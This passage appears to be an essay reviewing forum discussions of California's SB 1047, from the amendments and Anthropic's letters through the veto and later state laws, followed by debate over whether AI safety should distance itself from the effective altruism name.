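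The final bill was close to Greenblatt's position on two of these points. It had no performance test, and its fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations was 30% of 10^26, though a fixed threshold becomes a smaller share of training compute as models grow. The bill kept the low bar for harm.

But in June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) removed the limited duty exemption, in amendments that it said would "clarify and strengthen" the bill. Greenblatt thought this made compliance notably more expensive without making anyone safer. A developer could still argue in its safety protocol that its model was too weak to be dangerous, but companies behind the frontier could no longer avoid the duties before training. Much of Greenblatt's original case for the bill had rested on exemptions, and he became less sure about it, though he still thought it was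 probably net positive.

### The August amendments and Anthropic

Anthropic wanted much bigger changes. In a letter of 23 July, it told the Assembly's Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill but would if the legislature made all the amendments Anthropic proposed (Anthropic, 2024). It objected mainly to pre-harm enforcement, the state's power to penalise a developer for breaking safety duties before any harm occurs. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best practices for AI safety, so the state might enforce the wrong ones. Its own safety policy had taken months to write, and the company still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product.

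Anthropic proposed requiring companies to publish a safety plan and be honest about it, but letting them decide what was in it. If a catastrophe then happened partly because the plan was worse than best practice, the company would share liability. Anthropic added that people who doubted the risks could choose not to guard against them, "though they do so at their own peril". The AI safety researcher Michael Cohen called this line "jaw-dropping". His reaction is understandable, since they would be putting everyone else in peril too. Liability also deters a company only up to the value of what it owns, and the worst catastrophes would cost far more than that.

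On 15 August the Appropriations Committee passed the bill with amendments that met many of these demands. Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, explained them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms, rather than provide "reasonable assurance" that they wouldn't happen. Courts already use the reasonable care standard, which means the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. The amendments also dropped the planned Frontier Model Division and gave its most important jobs to the existing Government Operations Agency. One change made the bill more demanding by requiring developers to publish their safety protocols and audit reports instead of only sending them to the state.

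| What Anthropic asked for in July | What the final bill did |
|---|---|
| No Frontier Model Division | Abolished it and moved some powers to an existing agency |
| Penalties before harm only for imminent catastrophic risks, or for failing to publish, follow or be honest about a safety plan | Allowed penalties only for harm or an imminent threat; courts could issue orders earlier |
| Courts to consider the quality of the safety plan | Adopted |
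| No uniform pricing rules | Adopted |
| No duty on cloud companies to check their customers | Kept the duty |
| 15 days to report an incident | Kept 72 hours |
| Narrower whistleblower protection | Kept broad protection for employees |

The journalist Garrison Lovely told forum users about the changes the next day, in a post that reached 139 karma. He thought the new limits on enforcement before harm sounded worse than they were, and agreed with Cohen that lawyers would probably frighten most companies into complying anyway. That may be right, but oddly, under the final text, a developer that never published a safety plan could face a court order but no civil penalty until there was harm or an imminent threat. Even Anthropic had wanted the state to be able to enforce that duty before any harm.

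Lovely also wrote that no other major AI company was likely to support the bill. A commenter on his post cited a prediction market that gave Anthropic a 22% chance of endorsing it. Five days later, in a letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as about halfway between the original and what it had asked for, and said that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this. It still worried about how the state would use audits and court orders, and it disliked the 72-hour deadline, but it considered the burden on companies like itself feasible. Supporters of the bill often quoted the letter, though it was weaker than an endorsement.

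### Penalties before harm

One commenter on Lovely's post thought the original bill's two biggest problems were that the state could sue before any damage had occurred, and that companies could avoid a fixed computing threshold by splitting a large training run into several smaller ones. Another asked what was wrong with acting before damage, since the law does this with drunk driving and requires safety tests for new drugs. The first commenter answered that drunk driving is itself a crime, and that people can't be prosecuted for crimes they haven't committed. The reply was that drunk driving is a crime *because* it risks serious harm, even when the driver gets home safely.

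I think the drunk-driving comparison holds as far as the principle goes: legislatures can and do forbid risky behaviour.

Anthropic's objection was better because it concerned how much people knew about what makes an AI model dangerous. Police know how much alcohol makes a driver dangerous and can measure it in a minute, but nobody had an equivalent test for an AI model in 2024.

The same commenter misunderstood the amendments and called the removal of whistleblower protections "egregious". The amendments reduced what contractors had to do, but the final bill still barred developers from silencing or punishing employees who went to the state.

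Even the bill's critics on the forum tended to want a better version of it, and outright opposition came mostly from outside. The policy writer Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* that the bill mandated safety standards that did not exist, and that its liability rules would make it difficult or impossible to release frontier models openly. The *Open Letter* asking Newsom for a veto, with 228 signatories including several Berkeley professors, also predicted harm to open-source AI. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the August amendments but still saw "substantial problems" with how the bill worked. Other opponents attacked the bill as an EA project.

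Calvin answered the point about open models in an interview with 80,000 Hours, which the organisation shared on the forum as *Nathan Calvin on California's AI bill SB 1047*. He said the bill covered no existing model, not even the largest version of Meta's Llama, which had probably cost well under $100 million to train. But if Meta released a future Llama that could easily attack critical infrastructure, and someone cheaply removed its guardrail and used it for such an attack, Calvin didn't think Meta should be able to disclaim all responsibility. He acknowledged that people who value open models more highly may disagree.

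Calvin was less convincing when he said that companies would be fine under the bill if the risks turned out not to be real. The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that testing and compliance cost something either way. He replied that they cost little compared with training, and that people buy insurance without being certain their house will burn down.

### Calls and letters

On 12 August, three days before the committee vote, *Californians, tell your reps to vote yes on SB 1047!* (Elmore and De Simone, 2024) asked forum users to spend five minutes contacting legislators. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. A commenter who had worked in political offices said that a large number of messages gets noticed because so few people call about most issues. The commenter also picked out two committee members whose districts, Berkeley and San Francisco,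 probably contained many forum readers.

Forecasters were unsure the bill would succeed. One commenter on Lovely's post reported a 40% chance that it would become law and a 69% chance that it would reach Newsom. From those figures, the chance that Newsom would sign the bill if it reached him was roughly 58%, but the commenter gave 58% as the chance of a veto.

The bill did reach the governor, and on 12 September Thomas Woodside of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund asked forum users to write to him in *How You Can Support SB 1047* (ThomasW, 2024). He wanted short, original letters about how serious the risks were, without philosophy or technical detail, and suggested that each writer recruit five friends or relatives. About a dozen commenters said they had written or sent something. One, a Californian who had never written to a governor about a bill before, credited Woodside's post and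 a comment by the philosopher Will MacAskill, a founder of EA.

Others wondered how much the letters would achieve. A former government employee recalled that staff only counted such messages and didn't read them. Woodside agreed that nobody should spend more than ten minutes on one. Users also disagreed about whether people outside California should write. Woodside encouraged them to, and someone in New Zealand did, but another commenter warned that politicians often use letters from outsiders to show voters how much pressure they are resisting. Woodside said he had reason to think this wouldn't happen here, but didn't give the reason in the thread when a user asked for it.

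### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He said that regulating only large models could create a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not they involved critical decisions or sensitive data. He preferred laws against demonstrable risks, such as the deepfake laws he had recently signed.

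A forum user asked whether Newsom meant this or had given in to lobbying. Another, who admitted not being very well informed, guessed that it was "95%+ lip service". Nobody in the exchange had evidence about his motives. His reasons are in some tension, since he objected both that the bill covered too few models and that it demanded too much of those it covered. They make more sense as an argument for regulating how people use AI instead of how companies develop it. Ball, who had opposed SB 1047, disliked that idea too. In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, he worried that it would burden ordinary users of AI with too many disclosure forms and impact assessments.

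The legislature could have overridden the veto, but it hadn't overridden one since 1979. In *SB 1047 was vetoed, but public commentary now can assist future AI*, the campaign thanked forum users for their letters and asked them to express their disappointment publicly, so that politicians would expect public disapproval for the next veto. The campaign had found allies well beyond EA. By the sponsors' count, over 4,000 people had called Newsom's office in September, and the bill's supporters included more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies, several large unions and over 70 academics.

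Supporters also drew some comfort from who had opposed them. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, written from the supporters' side, pointed out that OpenAI, Meta and Google had all fought a bill that critics called a plot by big AI companies to shut out competitors. Anthropic, explaining the opposition to Newsom, faulted the bill's proponents for underrating the importance of avoiding unnecessary burdens "until very late in the process".

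### What became law

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, and this time Newsom signed. Before he signed it, a group of experts he had convened recommended an approach of "trust but verify". Anthropic (2025) endorsed the new bill outright, praising it for relying on disclosure and avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Anthropic had been less critical of SB 1047 when it gave Newsom its view in 2024.

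SB 53 keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations, published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections. It drops the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, the shutdown requirement and the checks on cloud customers. Its full duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. According to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, the bill defines catastrophe as the death or injury of at least 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Companies have 15 days to report most incidents, as Anthropic had wanted in July 2024.

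Under SB 53, the state can fine a company for failing to publish or follow its plan, even if nobody has been hurt. In that respect the law is stricter than the final SB 1047, though its duties are much lighter. Woodside had warned that a veto might leave the country without comparable protection for a couple of years. California had a law within one year, but it lets companies decide how much risk is acceptable.

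New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline as in SB 1047 (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

Outside audits took longer to return. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still planned to require them under SB 53 from 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow. On the forum, Kodama doubted that auditors needed so long, and noted that another state or the federal government could still act sooner. California removed the requirement before passing SB 53, but Illinois adopted one in July 2026. Its law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027 and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier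 developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The audits begin in 2028, two years later than they would have under SB 1047.

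## Should AI safety separate itself from the effective altruism name?

People who wanted to separate AI safety from EA meant at least three different things. Some wanted AI safety workers to stop using the EA label in public. Some wanted AI safety to have its own student groups, conferences and donors. Others wanted EA to give less attention to AI and more to other causes. Forum users often treated these as one proposal, but a person can want AI safety to have its own conferences and also want EA to talk about AI more.

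An earlier forum post, *Some quick notes on "effective altruism"*, had already raised doubts about the label. It pointed out that CEA had chosen its name carefully, but the wider community had started using it without making a deliberate choice. The post said the name might limit EA's growth if it put off skilled students and policymakers, and suggested that organisations talk about specific causes instead, or at least do some marketing research.

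In September 2023, Tom Barnes suggested in *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* that the two should become more separate. AI safety had developed mostly inside EA. Barnes wanted it to grow in the machine-learning world instead, while EA grew in other causes and as a movement in its own right. Barnes called this rough speculation.

Several commenters worried more about EA than about AI safety. One pointed out that if AI took over EA's events, people working on global health could easily leave, because they had many other places to go. EA spent about $400 million on global health in 2021, under 1% of the nearly $70 billion in development assistance for health that year.

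MacAskill had made a similar case in another thread. He feared that AI safety would take over EA, partly because local groups can count new AI safety researchers more easily than people who have thought hard about what to work on. He thought AI safety was now big enough to have its own movement. One commenter replied that separate conferences would stop people with different priorities from talking to each other. Another found it odd to protect EA by diverting scarce community-building money to its supposed rival. Rob Gledhill had already argued in *Why EA Community building* (June 2023) for keeping both EA groups and AI safety groups, because AI safety groups attract people who would never come to a discussion of how to do the most good.

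### The charge that SB 1047 was an EA project

By 2024 the EA name was associated with the collapse of FTX, whose founder had publicly promoted EA, and with the failed attempt to fire Altman. The movement's critics then used the name in a new way during the fight over SB 1047.

Ball (2024), in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, set out the charge in detail for the online magazine Pirate Wires. He wrote that the Center for AI Safety, which had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, had drafted the bill "in all but name". He traced Wiener's ties to EA to housing policy. Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to groups that want cities to build more homes, including $500,000 to one that sponsored a housing bill of Wiener's. Ball also noted that the center's leader, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded a startup that might have sold compliance services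 under SB 1047. Hendrycks announced he would divest after Pirate Wires reported on it.

Ball was largely right about where the bill came from, because the center's lobbying arm was one of the bill's sponsors. The housing link is much weaker, since it shows only that Wiener and Open Philanthropy both wanted more homes. Ball also quoted Calvin as saying that the center set up its lobbying arm after "lots of inquiries from policymakers, including Senator Wiener", which suggests that Wiener sought help.

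EAs did a lot to start the bill, but Ball was wrong to write that almost all relevant parties outside EA opposed it. The opponents did include the prominent researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, as well as Nancy Pelosi. But the state Senate had passed an early version almost unanimously, and large unions and many AI company employees came to support the bill. Ball mentioned Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most senior researchers in AI, only as people who lent credibility to EA's rhetoric.

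Avoiding the label probably wouldn't have protected SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety doesn't have "effective altruism" in its name, but Ball linked it to EA through its funding. A neutral name also looks like a disguise to a hostile reader, and Ball complained that the groups EA funded "bore nonpartisan and official-sounding names".

### A donor steps back

Donors also had to consider their reputations. Good Ventures, the philanthropy of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, announced in June 2024 that it would leave a handful of sub-causes, which received under 5% of its annual grants, and would not enter new causes in the near term. Good Ventures said that working in so many areas had "stretched us too thin", and that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision.

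In the forum thread *An update from Good Ventures*, one user listed the areas that, as far as they knew, Open Philanthropy could no longer fund: wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, digital minds and gene editing. Habryka said that it could apparently also no longer fund Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong.

Habryka guessed that part of the reason was reputation. Moskovitz at first agreed, and added that these areas "impose costs on the movement/EA brand and not just us personally". Research on digital minds, for example, might make people think AI safety was about conscious machines turning on their makers, as in the *Terminator* films. He later retracted his agreement, saying that readers had universally misunderstood it. He thought "PR risk" was too narrow a description because energy, attention, stress and political influence were all scarcer than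 money.

Some of Moskovitz's examples had nothing to do with reputation. He had thought about insect welfare for a long time and still wasn't convinced that it deserved money more than chickens, cows or pigs did. But he also said people in San Francisco blamed him for supporting the district attorney Chesa Boudin because of a 2019 grant to a group that backed Boudin in later years. Having FTX as a second big donor hadn't protected his reputation, since outsiders saw him as just another "adherent of SBF's worldview".

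Habryka replied that strange-sounding research had attracted other large donors to the movement, including Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin. Another commenter pointed out that the bad press had mostly concerned FTX and AI risk, not the areas Good Ventures was leaving. Moskovitz kept funding AI risk, which would have been an obvious thing to cut if he had only wanted to avoid bad press. That is a good reason to believe him when he said the decision to leave those areas wasn't all about PR.

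Habryka still thought reputation was the main cause. In the podcast *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, he claimed that a project now had to be *obviously* safe for the donor's reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts warned listeners that the episode was "pretty one sided".

The withdrawals gave AI safety a stronger reason to find more donors than to drop the effective altruism name. Moskovitz wanted other funders to share the decisions and the blame. Open Philanthropy has since moved in that direction. It directed over $100 million from other donors in 2024, and it renamed itself Coefficient Giving partly to signal that it no longer worked mainly for one donor.

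### Does the name put people off?

Nobody seems to have tested the effect of the name by showing two random groups the same AI safety proposal, telling only one group that effective altruists are behind it, and comparing the support.

The closest evidence comes from pilot studies in which Rethink Priorities showed about 1,200 UK adults the names and descriptions of several causes and ideas. People liked AI safety, pandemic preparedness and global catastrophic risk reduction slightly more than effective altruism. Longtermism, the view that positively influencing the far future is a key moral priority, came far behind all of them. Users of the prediction site Manifold had expected otherwise, giving a 72% chance that people would prefer "effective giving" to AI safety and a 67% chance that they would prefer effective altruism to global catastrophic risk reduction.

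These results give AI safety groups a mild reason to talk about AI safety without mentioning EA. They don't show that mentioning EA does any harm, because someone who likes AI safety more than EA may not care that an AI safety group has EA roots. In a separate pilot with about 2,100 US adults, people liked most of the terms much better after reading a description. Many seem to have had no opinion about the names alone.

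Most Americans have never heard of effective altruism. *Wave 2 of Pulse* (Elsey and Moss, 2025) surveyed about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025. Twelve per cent claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but 8% claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had made up. Elsey and Moss estimated from people's own explanations of effective altruism that only 1–2% really knew of it.

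Among people who knew of EA, 65–70% felt positive about it and 20–28% felt negative. Those who had also heard of FTX rated EA lower, averaging 4.4 against 5.6 on the stricter test of awareness. These figures rest on very few people, since 1% of the sample is only 56. Elsey also cautioned that some of the critics might simply have first heard of EA through FTX. *Pulse 2024* covers the first wave, for which Rethink Priorities surveyed 4,890 adults in mid-2024. Among those who clearly understood the term, 51% felt positive and 38% felt negative. Elsey and Moss found no reliable change between the waves.

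A campaign aimed at ordinary voters therefore probably loses little by mentioning EA, though it may lose more with Republicans than with Democrats. Among people who hadn't known of EA, 67% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans felt positive about it after reading a short description. The name could matter much more to legislators, journalists and engineers, but these surveys didn't examine those groups separately. Elsey and Moss did find more awareness of EA among people who had attended elite universities.

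### Allies, newcomers and variety

Separation appeals most to people who think AI safety needs allies who will never become EAs. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reported interviews with 17 AI safety experts. Eight thought the field was too insular, and six criticised its messaging. Adam Gleave, for example, wanted more cooperation with AI ethicists, who worry about problems such as bias and concentrated power. He compared the two groups to environmentalists who care about birds and environmentalists who care about sea levels, who have different priorities but many of the same goals.

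Richard Ngo told McLean that AI safety was too "structurally power-seeking", because it tried so hard to gain money and influence and kept so much secret. Ball had found the same phrase on LessWrong and used it against SB 1047. Ngo proposed that the movement earn legitimacy by being open about the risks. The interviewees' main complaints did not include the EA name, and AI safety researchers could publish in academic journals or drop their jargon without renaming anything.

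A separate movement also lets newcomers join without accepting EA's other views. One commenter on Barnes's post had met someone at EA's 2023 London conference who had done an AI safety fellowship but didn't know the conference would cover AI safety until someone suggested going. Another said many people in AI safety didn't share EA's openness to working on any cause and just wanted to prevent a disaster in the near future.

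CEA's new chief executive, Zach Robinson, had come in by the opposite route. In *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA* (2024), he recalled that a friend spent years trying to interest him in AI safety without mentioning EA, and failed. Robinson then joined Open Philanthropy because he wanted a career devoted to helping others as much as he could. At first he saw AI safety as a delusion of privileged tech workers, but he changed his mind after many hours of talking to people who took it seriously and were often vegans giving 10% of their income to the poor. His story and the London one both support Gledhill's case for two kinds of group.

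In his post, Robinson committed CEA to promoting EA's principles, such as impartiality, rather than any one cause. He wrote that "EA is not AI safety" and argued that mixing causes was useful in practice, because AI safety advocates had asked animal welfare campaigners for advice on regulation and on getting companies to adopt voluntary standards. In a 2019 survey, 42% of respondents said they had changed their main cause since joining EA.

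CEA was not proposing to give AI less attention. About 43% of the main-stage content at its 2023 conferences was about existential risk, compared with roughly 14% for global health and 10% for animal welfare. The remaining third dealt with questions common to all causes. Robinson expected AI safety to keep getting the most attention, though he worried that this could go too far. One reader was "genuinely confused" about what the principles meant for CEA's activities. Another worried that funders' preferences could bias EA's priorities, and suggested that funders who wanted community building to focus on existential risk should say so instead of calling the work general EA.

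### Saying where you came from

People who avoid the label can look as if they are hiding something. In March 2025 a forum post, *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, accused the company of being evasive about ties that anyone could check. The post suggested that Anthropic could simply acknowledge that many of its staff were "motivated by EA principles". The evasiveness left the author less confident that the company would be honest when the stakes were higher.

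A commenter on that post called the general habit of avoiding the EA label a "tragedy of the commons". Each cautious person who does this protects their own reputation, but EA loses the people who would have improved its image.

There are more respectable reasons for calling oneself "EA adjacent". In the comments on *EA Adjacency as FTX Trauma*, one user compared it to baseball, where people discount a prediction that the Yankees will win if it comes from a Yankees fan. They may likewise discount what an AI researcher says if the researcher admits to being an EA. Avoiding the label helps only until someone looks up the researcher's history, which then gives the listener a second reason for doubt. Another commenter wanted distance because of racism and sympathy for far-right views within EA, and so was rejecting the community rather than concealing a link to it. By contrast, the AI safety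 researcher Neel Nanda announced in *Neel Nanda's Quick takes* that he still identified as an effective altruist, "not EA adjacent".

### After 80,000 Hours turned to AI

When 80,000 Hours made AGI its focus in 2025, Robinson's chief of staff replied for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) that CEA's approach "remains the same today". *Stewardship*, which set out CEA's strategy that March, described the principles-first approach as "a doubling down on the status quo". But by then, many prominent EAs were describing themselves only as people who worked on AI safety.

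One essayist accepted that a neutral name helps an organisation find partners, but worried that its staff would forget their original motives and keep gathering influence without ever using it for what they had cared about. The essay describes, in fictionalised form, a retreat run by a former EA group that had taken a neutral name. Only three or four of the roughly 25 people there were vegetarian, and a talk on earning money to give away met with blank politeness. The essayist had also met graduates of an AI safety course who seemed unaware of existential risk. The course's introductory reading began with copyright, discrimination and faulty driverless cars.

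Arden Koehler, who runs 80,000 Hours' web programme, wanted it to keep teaching EA ideas even though its focus was now AI. In a personal memo, Koehler argued that nobody yet knew how to make AI go well, so the work needed people who would keep changing their plans and ask what was right despite pressure from money and hype. Koehler thought a new movement might meet this need better than EA, but would take too long to build.

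Commenters disagreed about whether EA was producing such people. One called its AI safety work a talent programme for Anthropic. Another replied that EAs made up over 80% of the people on the least glamorous safety projects the commenter had worked on, but usually under 25% of the trust and safety teams at the big companies. A third listed well-known safety researchers who seemed to have EA values. A sceptic pointed out that anyone who defines the best work as the kind EAs value will find EAs doing it, and that most of the people building the most powerful models aren't EAs.

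In 2023, MacAskill wanted AI safety to have its own movement, and by 2025 he thought it largely did. On university campuses, AI safety groups were often replacing EA ones. He didn't want EA to retreat to global health and animal welfare, and worried that people were using "principles-first" as cover for keeping the same old causes. He proposed that EA take on the neglected problems of a world with AGI, such as AI welfare, AI-assisted coups and the governance of space. These might occupy 15% of EAs at first and 30% or more later. He admitted that there were still few organisations for them to join.

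MacAskill also thought EA should stop worrying so much about its image. He argued that after FTX, the OpenAI board crisis and SB 1047, people would find EA controversial whatever it did, so a little more controversy would do less harm than it used to. That may be true for EA, but a group trying to pass a law still needs votes from people who dislike EA.

Other people in AI safety were looking for support well outside EA. Transformer's 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office that March. It argues that the field may be able to achieve its goals only with a broader base of support. Few Americans know of EA, so most people who join this way will probably have no EA label to drop.
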